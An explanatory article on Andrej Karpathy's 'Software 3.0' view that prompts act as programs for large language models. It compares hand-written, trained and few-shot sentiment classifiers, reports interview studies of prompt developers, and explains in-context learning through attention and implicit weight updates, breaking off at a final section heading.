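# Natural-language prompts as programs: the "Software 3.0" view of large language models

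## What does it mean to call a prompt a program?

"Software 3.0" is Andrej Karpathy's name for programs that people write as prompts and that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, carries out. A prompt is the text, sometimes with images, that someone gives a model to direct its output. The name follows Software 1.0, which is explicit code that people write, and Software 2.0, which is neural networks that get their behaviour from training on data. Karpathy wrote about Software 2.0 in a 2017 essay. He was a founding member of OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

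### Programs, networks and language models

A program is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out, usually on different inputs each time. A processor executes only very simple numerical instructions, and the first programmers supplied these directly by connecting circuits or entering binary code. Later programmers used notations closer to human language. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, traces this history from assembly language to FORTRAN, the first high-level language, in 1957, and to C in 1973. Many programmers fiercely resisted FORTRAN until it proved its worth.

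Text in a high-level language does nothing until another program compiles or interprets it. A compiler translates the whole text into processor instructions before the program runs. An interpreter is a running program that reads the text of another program and carries out its instructions as it goes. With an interpreter, editing the text changes the program's behaviour without a separate translation step.

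A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. To set them, training software feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After very many repetitions, training ends, and the weights stay fixed while people use the network.

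An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions. The context window is everything the model can process at one time. In a finished product, it may include a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages), the user's messages, documents, and the model's own earlier output. An agent combines a model with software that runs it in a loop, performs the actions specified in its output, such as a search or a command, and adds the results to the context window.

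### The argument of June 2025

Karpathy made the case for Software 3.0 in a keynote, *Andrej Karpathy: Software Is Changing (Again)* (Y Combinator, 2025). He began by comparing the neural networks of the previous decade to "fixed function computers", using the example of AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012. AlexNet takes a photograph and returns a category, and no input can make it do a different task, such as translating a sentence. Anyone who wants a different function has to retrain the network.

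According to Karpathy, LLMs ended that restriction, because the same weights can translate, summarise or classify depending on the text they are given first. He concluded that "your prompts are now programs that program the LLM", and added that the programming language is English. His example was sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a piece of text is favourable or unfavourable. A developer can write Python code for this, train a network, or give an LLM a few labelled examples and let it label the next one. With the LLM, the developer can change the classifier by changing the examples.

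An image classifier computes an output y from its weights w and an input x, so y = f(w, x), and freezing w leaves a single function of x. An LLM also takes a prompt p, so y = f(w, p, x). With w frozen, each choice of p gives a function of x alone, and changing p changes that function. An interpreter has the same form, since it takes a program and that program's input and returns what the program would return.

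Being able to fix one input and get a function of the other does little to show that the fixed input is a program, though. An adding machine also takes two inputs, and fixing one of them at 3 produces a device that adds three, but nobody would call the number 3 a program. An interpreter differs from an adding machine in the range of functions that its first input can select. Karpathy's claim is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on how many different tasks text can get a single set of weights to perform. The model's arithmetic also doesn't mark where the prompt p ends and the input x begins. Both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and the developer thinks of some of them as the program and the rest as its input.

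Karpathy also compared the parts of an LLM system to the parts of a computer. The model corresponds to the processor and the context window to memory, and the model coordinates memory and computation to solve problems. Typing into ChatGPT resembles typing commands at a terminal. The code editor Cursor can run on models from several companies, much as a conventional application can run on Windows, Linux or a Mac. He placed the field roughly where computing was in the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that many people shared a central one remotely.

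An LLM does not accumulate experience from one session to the next as a new employee would. Karpathy compared it to film characters who wake each morning with no memory of the previous day. If the model needs to know something about a particular company or task that it did not learn in training, someone has to put it in the context window, which makes filling the window a kind of programming. The comparison between the model and a processor is less exact, because a model's weights also hold a great deal of general knowledge and a bare processor holds none.

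In one talk, Karpathy described the LLM as a computer, a processor and an operating system. These differ in conventional machines, where a processor is hardware and an operating system is a program that runs on it. But all three are fixed mechanisms that carry out instructions someone else can replace, and calling a prompt a program requires only this. The mechanism does not have to be dependable, and Karpathy did not say that LLMs are. He told his audience that they make things up, that they fail at easy problems while solving hard ones, and that malicious text can misdirect them.

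### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists were discussing programs written in ordinary language decades before anyone could run one. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of developers who build software around prompts, opens with a sceptical 1979 remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

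In 2020, GPT-3 overcame the first half of that difficulty, more or less as a by-product of its single training objective, predicting the next token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this network of 175 billion weights and tests it on translation, question answering, arithmetic and many other tasks without retraining it for each one. In the "few-shot" condition, the prompt contained several worked examples followed by an unfinished one. For instance, a prompt might list English words with their French equivalents and stop after "cheese", leaving the model to supply "fromage". In the "zero-shot" condition, the prompt contained only a description of the task. Results varied widely from task to task. Performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

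In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell treated writing prompts as a kind of programming. They argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt often do not teach GPT-3 a task, but point it to one it already learned in training. If so, a well-chosen description might work as well as examples or better, and they reported translation prompts for which it did. Because GPT-3 continued documents, prompt writers still had to write the opening of a document that would naturally go on to contain the answer. Later models need much less of this because developers train them to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues credit that further training with making natural-language programming feasible and widespread.

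In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Karpathy wrote on Twitter that "the hottest new programming language is English" (quoted in Wang, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*). The post was still pinned to his profile when he gave the 2025 talk. The label "Software 3.0" had already appeared, in a different sense, in a 2023 essay on the "AI engineer" in Shawn Wang's newsletter, Latent Space. Wang uses it to mean conventional code and trained models working together, and he believes this is why engineers who build such combinations have done far better than people who only write prompts. He noted in 2025 that he and Karpathy still disagreed slightly about this. The disagreement has some substance, because Wang sees the prompt as one component of the program rather than the program itself.

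In early 2023, Matt Welsh, a computer scientist now at Palantir, took nearly the opposite view of whether prompting is programming. His essay "The End of Programming" predicted that trained AI systems would replace most hand-written software. Welsh told Communications of the ACM that instructing an LLM is like asking someone to pick up grapefruit at the shop: the person asking states the goal but not the steps. He expects that as machines become more intelligent, instructing them will not look like programming at all. He also pointed out that nobody could write down an algorithm for summarising an article, though LLMs now do it every day.

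Welsh's shopping request describes well what happens when a person asks for something once and can look at the result. If the grapefruit is the wrong kind, the person asks again. A company that attaches the same few sentences to every customer order has a problem much closer to a programmer's, because it cannot look at each result and has to decide in advance what the words should lead to.

### The restatement of April 2026

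Karpathy returned to the subject on April 20, 2026, at an event for company founders and researchers that the venture capital firm Sequoia described in *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy: From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), he speaks of everything the model has in front of it (its context window) rather than just the prompt. He also now calls the model an interpreter instead of a processor: "what's in the context window is your lever over the interpreter".

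He also explained why these models can perform so many tasks, which he had mostly taken for granted in the 2025 talk. Text from the internet contains traces of an enormous number of tasks, so a network that learns to predict it must implicitly learn to perform many of them. He said this makes the network a programmable computer "in a certain sense", and gave two examples. In one, an agent installs software by following a block of text instead of running an installation script. In the other, a single request to an image model made unnecessary an app he had built to illustrate restaurant menus.

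The wider formulation, in which the entire context window is the program, suits agents better than the old one. An agent may start from a page of instructions and, an hour later, be working from a window full of search results, error messages and its own notes, all of which affect what it does next. But this also means that much of the program did not exist when the developer finished writing, and that some of it comes from strangers, such as the author of a web page the agent opened. Conventional programs can also alter their own code while running, but programmers generally avoid this because the results are hard to predict.

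The phrase "The Context Window as the New Program" is a heading in the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which Karpathy posted on his blog and says an LLM wrote. On stage he made a weaker claim, calling the context a lever. When he described having LLMs turn a pile of documents into an organised wiki, he remarked that "this is not even a program", because no code could have done the job before. He evidently uses "program" in two senses, for anything that directs a computer and for the traditional code that programmers write.

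In the same conversation, he distinguished the two kinds of software by what each can automate. Conventional computers automate what people can specify in code, while LLMs do best at tasks whose results someone can verify, because developers can then reward correct answers in training. He also speculated that today's arrangement, with neural networks running on top of conventional computers, might one day be reversed, so that the network controls the system and uses the conventional processor for exact work.

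### When a prompt counts as a program

Karpathy counts any prompt as a program for the model. Researchers who want to study how people build software need a narrower definition, and Liang and colleagues, who interviewed 20 developers, offer one. They start from an existing definition of a program as a set of specifications, possibly with variable inputs, that a computing device can execute or interpret. They then define a prompt program as a prompt that accepts variable inputs, that a model can interpret to act or generate output, and that runs inside a software application or other code. The developer writes the prompt before it receives its inputs.

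Suppose a developer pastes an error message into ChatGPT and asks what went wrong. Under this definition, that request is not a prompt program, even if the model answers it well. It has no place for a different input, so it can't be reused for other errors, and no larger piece of software runs it.

A developer of a video-meeting product might write a prompt instructing a model to read a meeting transcript and return a bulleted list of one participant's tasks, with deadlines. The developer writes the instructions once, leaving blanks for the transcript and the participant's name. After each meeting, the product fills in the blanks and sends the completed prompt to the model. Thousands of people may depend on the prompt without ever reading it, and it has to work on transcripts that the developer mostly won't see.

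The definition is arguably stricter than it should be. Plenty of ordinary programs take no input, and a script that someone runs once and deletes is still a program. The researchers' general definition says only that a program may take variable inputs; they make inputs a requirement when they extend the definition to prompts. Under the general definition, the request about the error message could fairly be called a very short program. The stricter version is still useful because a developer who relies on one prompt to handle unseen inputs has to test it, track its versions, and consider how changes to the underlying model might affect it, whereas someone who asks a single question can just read the answer.

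The definition also covers chatbots, custom versions of ChatGPT (already over three million in January 2024) and agents that take arbitrary requests. In all of these, the system prompt is the prompt program, and whatever the user types is input to it. So the request about the error message is not itself a program, but input to one that the chatbot's developer wrote. Whoever wrote the request could easily make it a program by replacing the particular error with a blank and putting the text, otherwise unchanged, into a tool that runs whenever the team's software fails to build.

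## How does prompting differ from writing code and from training a network?

Karpathy's example, sentiment classification, is small enough to work through in full, using film reviews. The task becomes difficult when a reviewer praises a film at length before saying that it disappointed them. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?* (2002), often found this pattern in a collection of online reviews and called it "thwarted expectations". One of their examples, a review of a Sylvester Stallone film, opens with "This film should be brilliant", praises the plot, the actors and the supporting cast, and ends "However, it can't hold up".

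### One review, three classifiers

A programmer might begin with lists of telling words. The researchers asked two computer science graduate students to choose such words, and turned each student's choices into a procedure that counts them. In Python, the shorter lists give something like this:

```python
POSITIVE = {"dazzling", "brilliant", "phenomenal", "excellent", "fantastic"}
NEGATIVE = {"suck", "terrible", "awful", "unwatchable", "hideous"}

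def classify(words):
    score = sum(w in POSITIVE for w in words) - sum(w in NEGATIVE for w in words)
    if score > 0:
        return "positive"
    if score < 0:
        return "negative"
    return "tie"
```

The Stallone review contains "brilliant" and none of the negative words, so the function wrongly returns "positive". The programmer can see exactly why, and might change the function to count only the words after the last "however". But the phrase "it can't hold up" is on neither list, so the result is a tie until the programmer adds it. The new rule also ignores the praise in "A brilliant film; the cinema, however, was freezing".

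On 1,400 reviews, half of them positive, these lists were right 58% of the time and the other student's lists 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then made a third set of lists after looking at word counts in the reviews, and it was right 69% of the time. It included "still" and the question mark, which hardly anyone would think of without seeing the counts. Question marks turn up in complaints such as "What was the director thinking?"

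A trained classifier also adds up evidence, but training software decides how much each piece counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook draft, give an example with six features:

z = 2.5 × (number of positive words) − 5.0 × (number of negative words) − 1.2 (if "no" appears) + 0.5 × (number of first- and second-person pronouns) + 2.0 (if "!" appears) + 0.7 × (natural logarithm of the length) + 0.1

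The probability that the review is positive is then P = 1/(1 + e^−z). The weights are illustrative; in practice, training would set them from labelled reviews. The textbook's test review calls a film "hokey" but then praises the cast and the music. For that review, z is 0.833 and P is 0.70, so the classifier correctly labels it positive.

The same formula fails badly on the Stallone review. The review contains "brilliant" and "great" once each, "good" twice, and no negative words, and it is about 44 words and punctuation marks long. That gives z = 10 + 2.65 + 0.1 = 12.75 and P = 0.999997.

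To correct the mistake, someone labels the review negative and runs more training. For a classifier of this kind, each training step subtracts η(P − y)x from each weight, where x is the feature it multiplies, y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, one step lowers the weight on positive words from 2.5 to 2.1, the weight on length from 0.7 to 0.32, and the constant from 0.1 to 0. The Stallone review is still classified as positive, with P above 0.999. But P for the "hokey" review drops from 0.70 to 0.11, so the classifier now gets wrong a review it used to get right.

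Training on thousands of reviews evens out such conflicts, but it cannot supply missing information, and these six features do not record word order. To get both reviews right, the weights would have to count praise against a film or rely on accidents such as how often the reviewer writes "I". Pang and colleagues trained real classifiers on the presence or absence of 16,165 different words. Their best accuracy was 82.9%, and they expected reviews like the Stallone one to remain difficult. A neural network that processes the words in order can learn how "however" affects a sentence if enough of the labelled reviews contain it.

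The third method needs only a few lines of text:

```
Label each film review "positive" or "negative".

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Label: negative

Review: Silly from start to finish, and I grinned all the way through.
Label: positive

Review: Gorgeous to look at, but I stopped caring after ten minutes.
Label: negative

Review: (text of the Stallone review)
Label:
```

A current LLM will almost certainly continue this with "negative". It has already learned what "however" does from its general training on text, so the developer needs neither a rule about the word nor a collection of reviews that contain it. Even GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could handle simple cases. An article published by MIT describes a toy example in which GPT-3.5, given three labelled tweets, did at least as well as an earlier trained system.

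### What each method costs

| | Hand-written function | Trained classifier | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person writes | Word lists and rules | Labels for many reviews, and a choice of features or network | An instruction and a few labelled reviews |
| What turns it into behaviour | An interpreter or compiler | A training run | An LLM that a company has already trained |
| Cost of a change | An edit and a test | New labels, another training run and a test | An edit and a test |
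| Finding a fault | Trace the steps to a line | Read the weights if there are few; otherwise look for patterns in the errors | Change the wording and compare outputs |
| Work per review | A few look-ups per word | Six multiplications here, millions or more in a large network | Up to one multiplication per weight for every token |
| What the person can guarantee | The exact output for any input | The same output for the same input; accuracy only as an estimate | Accuracy only as an estimate, and the output may vary between runs |

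A prompt is easy to change but takes a lot of computation to run. GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion weights for every token, so a prompt of 150 tokens requires about 26 trillion multiplications. Many later models use only some of their weights for each token, but they still need vastly more than six multiplications. Model providers usually charge by the token. At one dollar per million tokens, labelling a million reviews with this prompt would cost about $150, while the hand-written function would do it for almost nothing. The model also has to process the prompt's examples again with every review, unless the provider saves the intermediate results, whereas a trained network no longer needs its labelled examples because training has stored their effect in the weights.

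The textbook classifier has so few weights that a person can predict its behaviour exactly. One more negative word in the "hokey" review would subtract 5.0 from z and reverse the label. No one can do this calculation by hand for an LLM or any other large trained network, but people can measure its error rate. If a classifier labels 82.9% of 1,400 reviews correctly, its accuracy on similar reviews is probably within about two percentage points of that figure. Testing a prompt on 1,400 reviews supports the same kind of conclusion, but either test gives little evidence about accuracy on other kinds of reviews.

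Jurafsky and Martin still described training on labelled examples as the most common way to classify text in their August 2025 draft. They consider prompting powerful, but warn that LLMs often make things up and may not be able to explain why they chose a label.

### The dataset as source code

Karpathy's 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, treats every possible program as a point in a space. A programmer picks out a single point by writing code line by line. To train a network, a developer instead states a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples or winning at Go, and chooses an architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers). The architecture defines a region of the space, and training searches that region for weights that meet the goal.

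Karpathy concluded that the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and that training compiles the dataset into a finished network, much as a compiler turns C++ into a file that a processor can run. He expected most people on programming teams to label, clean and extend the data, and a few to maintain the training code. When the network failed on a rare case, the team would add more labelled examples of it.

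Training a network is only partly like compiling a program. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code for every input, whereas a dataset specifies what the network should do only for the inputs it contains. The network's behaviour on other inputs depends on the architecture, the starting weights and even the order of the examples. A dataset is therefore as much like a collection of test cases as it is like source code.

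Vicki Boykis replied in *Data ex machina* (2017) that the essay left out most of the work. Building a network involves collecting and cleaning data, selecting features, and designing, training and evaluating the network. Boykis thought computers could take over only the design and training, and that the other steps needed hand-written code and human judgement.

People who write prompts skip most of the work on this list because a company has already done it. They still have to evaluate the result, which requires data. The film-review prompt contains three labelled reviews, but measuring how well it works would take hundreds more.

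In the essay, Karpathy claimed several advantages for networks over ordinary code, and prompted LLMs have kept only some of them. An LLM still consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so engineers can design chips for it. But its running time is not constant, as Karpathy said a network's was. He had in mind networks that process each input in one pass, with the same number of operations every time and almost no danger of an infinite loop. An LLM makes one pass for every token it writes. Each pass takes nearly the same amount of computation, as Karpathy noted in his 2025 talk, but the number of passes varies. A model may answer "negative" immediately or write several hundred words of working first, and it needs a limit on its output in case it never stops. Memory use also grows, because the system stores intermediate results for each token in the context window.

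Networks were also supposed to be portable, able to run on almost any hardware. An LLM is still portable if its weights are available, but a prompt that works with one model may not work with another. The essay's example of agility was removing half of a network's channels (the parallel parts of each layer) and retraining it, which makes it run twice as fast but perform slightly worse. Someone who rents a model from a company cannot do this and can only switch to a smaller one, but they can change the model's behaviour without retraining it.

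Joint training is harder to replace with prompts. If one network feeds its output into another, training can adjust both at once to improve the final result. Two prompts that exchange ordinary text can't be trained together this directly, so a developer usually has to adjust them by trial and error.

All the faults that Karpathy admitted in 2017 also apply to LLMs. He wrote that it is very hard to tell how a large network works, and that developers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can also absorb biases from their training data without anyone noticing, and attackers can design inputs that fool them. These faults are harder to fix by prompting, because the person who discovers one often can't retrain the model. A Software 2.0 team could add a thousand labelled examples of the case that went wrong, while a prompt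 writer can add an instruction or a few examples and then check whether anything else has changed.

### How networks replaced code in Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turns camera images into steering and acceleration. When Karpathy worked on it, neural networks recognised things in the images, and a large amount of C++ code handled much of the rest. Some of that code combined information from different cameras and from successive moments. To write such code by hand, programmers have to anticipate, for instance, how a lorry will look as it moves from one camera's view to another's. As the networks grew larger and more capable, the team transferred this work to them and deleted the code. In the 2025 talk, Karpathy said that Software 2.0 "ate through the software stack" and that he saw the same thing happening again with LLMs.

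Karpathy ran Tesla's AI work and was well placed to know, but he gave no figures for how much code the team deleted or how much remained. The case shows that a network can take over functions one at a time as it becomes good enough, but not that networks end up replacing code in general. Bytepawn's *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (2025) rejects that larger claim and reports that many engineers dislike the version numbers because they make the older kinds of software sound obsolete. Karpathy's advice in the talk was more moderate than his numbering. He told students to become fluent in all three kinds, since each has advantages, and to choose between them for each piece of functionality.

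### What people can specify and what they can verify

In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy uses the contrast between specifying and verifying to predict which tasks suit which kind of software. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to forecast which jobs computers would affect was to ask whether a person could write down the procedure, as with bookkeeping or typing. For trained networks, he thinks the best guide is whether software can check the result. It must be possible to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and score each one automatically.

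Film reviews fit this well. The students' word lists did poorly, but many reviewers give star ratings, which Pang and colleagues could use to label 2,053 reviews without doing any by hand.

The contrast is more about training than prompting. A company needs automatic scores to train a model in this way, while someone writing a prompt benefits from training already done. Karpathy linked verification to Software 2.0 in the 2025 essay and to LLMs at Sequoia's event in April 2026.

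Karpathy added at the event that a model's abilities also depend on what its developers choose to include in the training data. He attributed the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess to that data. He also complained that the best models of early 2026 could reorganise a 100,000-line program and yet advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home.

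LLMs can write acceptable letters of condolence, even though people can neither specify nor verify this task. No procedure reliably produces a good letter, and no program can measure whether it gave comfort. The bereaved person reads it once, so nobody can send a thousand versions to see which works best. LLMs can presumably write these letters because the text they learned from contains so many of them, along with so much advice about writing them. Karpathy's essay allows for such cases. Where there is nothing to verify, he writes, good performance has to come from generalisation or from "weaker means like imitation". His contrast between what people can specify and what they can verify is therefore more useful for predicting where models will improve fastest than for determining what they can do at all.

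Karpathy weakened the contrast further in 2026 by conceding that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that tasks differ in how easy this is. For writing, he suggested a council of LLM judges. If a panel of models counts as verification, hardly any task is unverifiable. Such a council could score thousands of condolence letters, which would satisfy all three conditions, but training would then favour whatever the judges score highly, which may have little to do with whether a letter comforts its reader.

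Some tasks are also only partly verifiable. A program can pass all its tests and still be bloated and awkward, which is how Karpathy described much of the code that agents wrote for him. He suspected that training rewarded elegance too little or not at all. He repeatedly failed to get a model to simplify microGPT, his deliberately tiny program for training a language model.

### What developers say about writing prompts

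Models come without a manual, as Karpathy also observed, so developers have to learn what a prompt will do by using it. To study how they do this, Liang and colleagues held 45-minute video interviews for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* with 20 developers who had each written at least one prompt program. The participants had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had written a median of ten prompt programs. Seventeen had the prompt open while they discussed it.

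The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interview material instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into themes, and looked for more participants who might contradict their findings so far. After 14 interviews they judged that little new was emerging, but continued to 20. They then sent a summary and draft findings to the participants and an outside researcher, and the nine people who replied broadly agreed.

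Programmers can learn a lot about ordinary code by reading it, but the interviewees learned what a prompt did mainly by running it, forming a theory about the model's behaviour, changing the text and running it again. Their theories often conflicted. Nine of them put examples in their prompts to improve the results, while three believed that doing so made the output too much like the examples.

Small details in prompts had effects that nobody could have deduced. One developer wanted explanations of code that a sixth grader could understand, but the model's explanations were too long. Adding to the prompt that sixth graders "don't really like reading" made them shorter.

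The interviewees found faults hard to locate. A programmer can pause ordinary code partway through and inspect it, but they had no way to do this with a prompt. Six of them described changing things more or less at random until the problem went away. Adding new requirements sometimes made the model ignore older ones. One developer had to rewrite many prompts after a minor change of model version "broke almost everything".

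Experience did not make developers confident in their predictions. Eleven of the 20 said they were not always sure of their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the model would respond to a prompt, and two of these had written 35 and 40 prompt programs. Another participant said of predicting a model's behaviour, "I have never been confident", and did not expect to become so. The most prolific participant, with more than 100 prompt programs, was not among the eleven but may not have felt confident either.

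Twenty interviews are enough to establish that capable programmers in several kinds of work have these difficulties, but not how common the difficulties are, particularly since the researchers found many participants through their own contacts. The study also recorded participants' confidence instead of measuring their skill. To test skill directly, researchers could ask novices and experienced prompt writers to predict the effect of changing a prompt, then run it and compare the result with the prediction. They would need to run a similar test with ordinary code, because programmers also misjudge the effects of code changes.

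The interviews took place between February and August 2024, according to *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that reuses 16 of them. Models have become much better at following instructions since then, and the original paper predicted that prompts would become less fragile, but that the ambiguity of natural language would remain a problem and testing would still be necessary.

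The follow-up adds evidence from 2025. The researchers watched eight students change prompts in their own projects, and had 50 developers (including those eight) rate what they needed to know when changing a prompt. The researchers drew up 50 questions about these needs and compared them with the features of 72 tools, some examined as late as October 2026. No tool answered 16 of the questions.

One of the 16 questions is whether the test examples represent the inputs that a prompt will receive in practice. Of the developers who rated this question, 90% said it came up often, and 90% said help with it would be very useful. These percentages probably overstate the need, because respondents rated a question only if they had marked the broader task as frequent or worth supporting. The survey also had a response rate of about 5%.

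In the sessions the researchers watched, developers did most of their checking by hand. They read outputs one after another, switched between old and new results, and put screenshots side by side. Some of the faults were outside the prompt. One student's agent for playing a video game had trouble partly because ordinary code included hidden levels in the game description it sent to the model.

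## How can text alone change what a fixed network does?

In the textbook classifier for film reviews, a positive word always counts for 2.5, whatever else the review contains, and only more training can change that. Nearly all LLMs, by contrast, are transformers, which multiply numbers computed from the text by one another as well as by stored weights. One part of a prompt can therefore change what the network does with another part while the weights stay the same.

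### From tokens to a prediction

The film-review prompt ends with the Stallone review and the word "Label:". A transformer first looks up each token in a table of weights and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (80 in Meta's Llama 2 70B). Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and updates the vector at every position in the text.

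Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices, which gives that position a query, a key and a value. To update the final position, the head takes that position's query q and the key kᵢ of each position i so far, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. Leaving out a scaling constant, it then computes

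aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The fractions aᵢ add up to one, and the output is a mixture of the values vᵢ in those proportions. With only two positions, scored 2 and 0, the head would mix their values in the proportions 0.88 and 0.12. Training fixed the three matrices, but the proportions depend on the text. A "however" later in the review can therefore change how much "brilliant" contributes to the prediction.

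The block adds the heads' outputs to the vector already at each position. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Information from the rest of the prompt reaches this layer only through what attention has added to the vector. After the last block, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

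If a developer swaps the labels on the three example reviews, the keys and values at those positions change. This changes the mixture that reaches the final colon, and therefore the probability of "negative". This mechanism explains why different text leads to different output, but not why the model so often performs the task that the examples illustrate.

### Why predicting text leads to in-context learning

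An LLM is trained to predict many kinds of document with one set of weights, including French glossaries, lists of chess openings and pages of football results. Weights that always predicted French after an English noun would do well on the glossaries and badly on everything else. Training error falls further if the network uses the earlier lines of each document to predict the later ones. Nobody has to label a glossary as a translation exercise, because each line already pairs a word with its translation. A few-shot prompt resembles the opening of another such document.

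Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described a simple mechanism that models learn in training and that lets them use earlier text to predict what comes next. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that it will follow again. If a story introduces Anna Kowalska and later mentions "Anna", the head makes "Kowalska" more likely, even if that name never appeared in the training data. The researchers argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning beyond literal copying, including in large models.

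Copying cannot account for a model that labels a review it has never seen. Later researchers gave a mathematical form to Reynolds and McDonell's idea that examples mostly point to tasks the model already knows. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, review this work, including a theory that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. If t stands for a possible task, the theory can be written roughly as

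P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(answer | query, t) × P(t | examples)

Each example shifts probability towards the tasks that would make that example likely. The theory fits a 2022 experiment in which giving the examples random labels did not dramatically lower accuracy, since even badly labelled reviews show that the task is to label reviews. But other researchers found that larger models began to follow switched labels. If examples could only point to familiar tasks, writing a prompt would be more like choosing from a menu than programming. But a current LLM will almost certainly follow a prompt that defines "positive" as the label for bad reviews, though very little of its training text uses the word that way.

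A network trained only to continue text may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, as if continuing an exam paper. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses and then, usually, on judgements about which of two responses is better. Afterwards, a description of a task can often replace the several examples that were needed before.

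### The prompt as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues show that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is mathematically the same as the effect of a small change to the block's weights. In the simplest case, they write a block as

T(C, x) = f(W A(C, x) + b)

Here x is the token the block is processing, C is the context (the prompt), and A(C, x) is the attention layer's output at x. W is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer, b is a fixed vector added to the result, and f is everything that follows. Without the prompt, the attention layer outputs A(x).

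They then look for a change ΔW that makes the block produce the same output from x alone as it did from C and x. It is enough to match what enters f:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

If δA = A(C, x) − A(x) is the difference that the prompt makes to the attention output, subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = W δA

A column vector u multiplied by the row vector A(x)ᵀ gives a matrix. When this matrix multiplies A(x), the result is u times A(x)ᵀA(x), which is u times the squared length of A(x). Dividing by that squared length gives a matrix that turns A(x) into exactly u. Choosing u = W δA solves the equation:

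ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Such a matrix has rank 1, because all its rows are multiples of a single row. The formula works whenever A(x) is not zero. Other matrices also satisfy the equation, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It maps any vector at right angles to A(x) to zero.

Suppose that W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, that A(x) = (1, 0), and that the prompt changes the attention output to A(C, x) = (1, 1). With the prompt and the original weights, the block computes W(1, 1) = (2, 1). To get the equivalent change of weights, note that δA = (0, 1) and W δA = (0, 1). The squared length of A(x) is 1, so

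ΔW = (0, 1)ᵀ (1, 0) = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

W + ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 1]]

With the new weights and no prompt, the block computes [[2, 0], [1, 1]] (1, 0) = (2, 1), as before. With the original weights and no prompt, it produces (2, 0).

The formula contains A(x), so the weight change depends on the token as well as the prompt. For a second token, attention might produce (0, 1) without the prompt and (0, 2) with it. The prompt makes the same difference as before, (0, 1), and the correct result is W(0, 2) = (0, 2). But the weights computed for the first token give [[2, 0], [1, 1]] (0, 1) = (0, 1), the same result as the original weights without the prompt. The second token needs its own change, [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. A prompt is therefore equivalent to a different set of weights for each token, and in general no single set can replace it.

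The network also never computes ΔW. Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because it belongs to a different calculation that would have given the same answer. The identity holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network produces gibberish with or without a prompt, and the formula still describes exactly how the prompt changes the output. The identity therefore cannot explain why trained models follow the instructions in prompts.

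The researchers look for that explanation in the sequence of changes as the prompt gets longer. Adding one token at a time gives a series of matrices, and each step in the series has the form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They concede that this form proves little, because any series of changes can be written that way. In a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, however, the change is exactly one step of ordinary training on the examples in the prompt. A transformer can therefore have weights that make it learn from examples in this way, but this doesn't show that LLMs have such weights.

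The researchers also compared the two processes in a transformer trained on linear regression. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a linear rule, the rule differed from prompt to prompt, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. They computed the implicit weight changes that the examples produced, and separately trained the feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in much the same direction. This is better evidence of learning than the identity, but it comes from a small network and an artificial task.

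### Extending the result to current models

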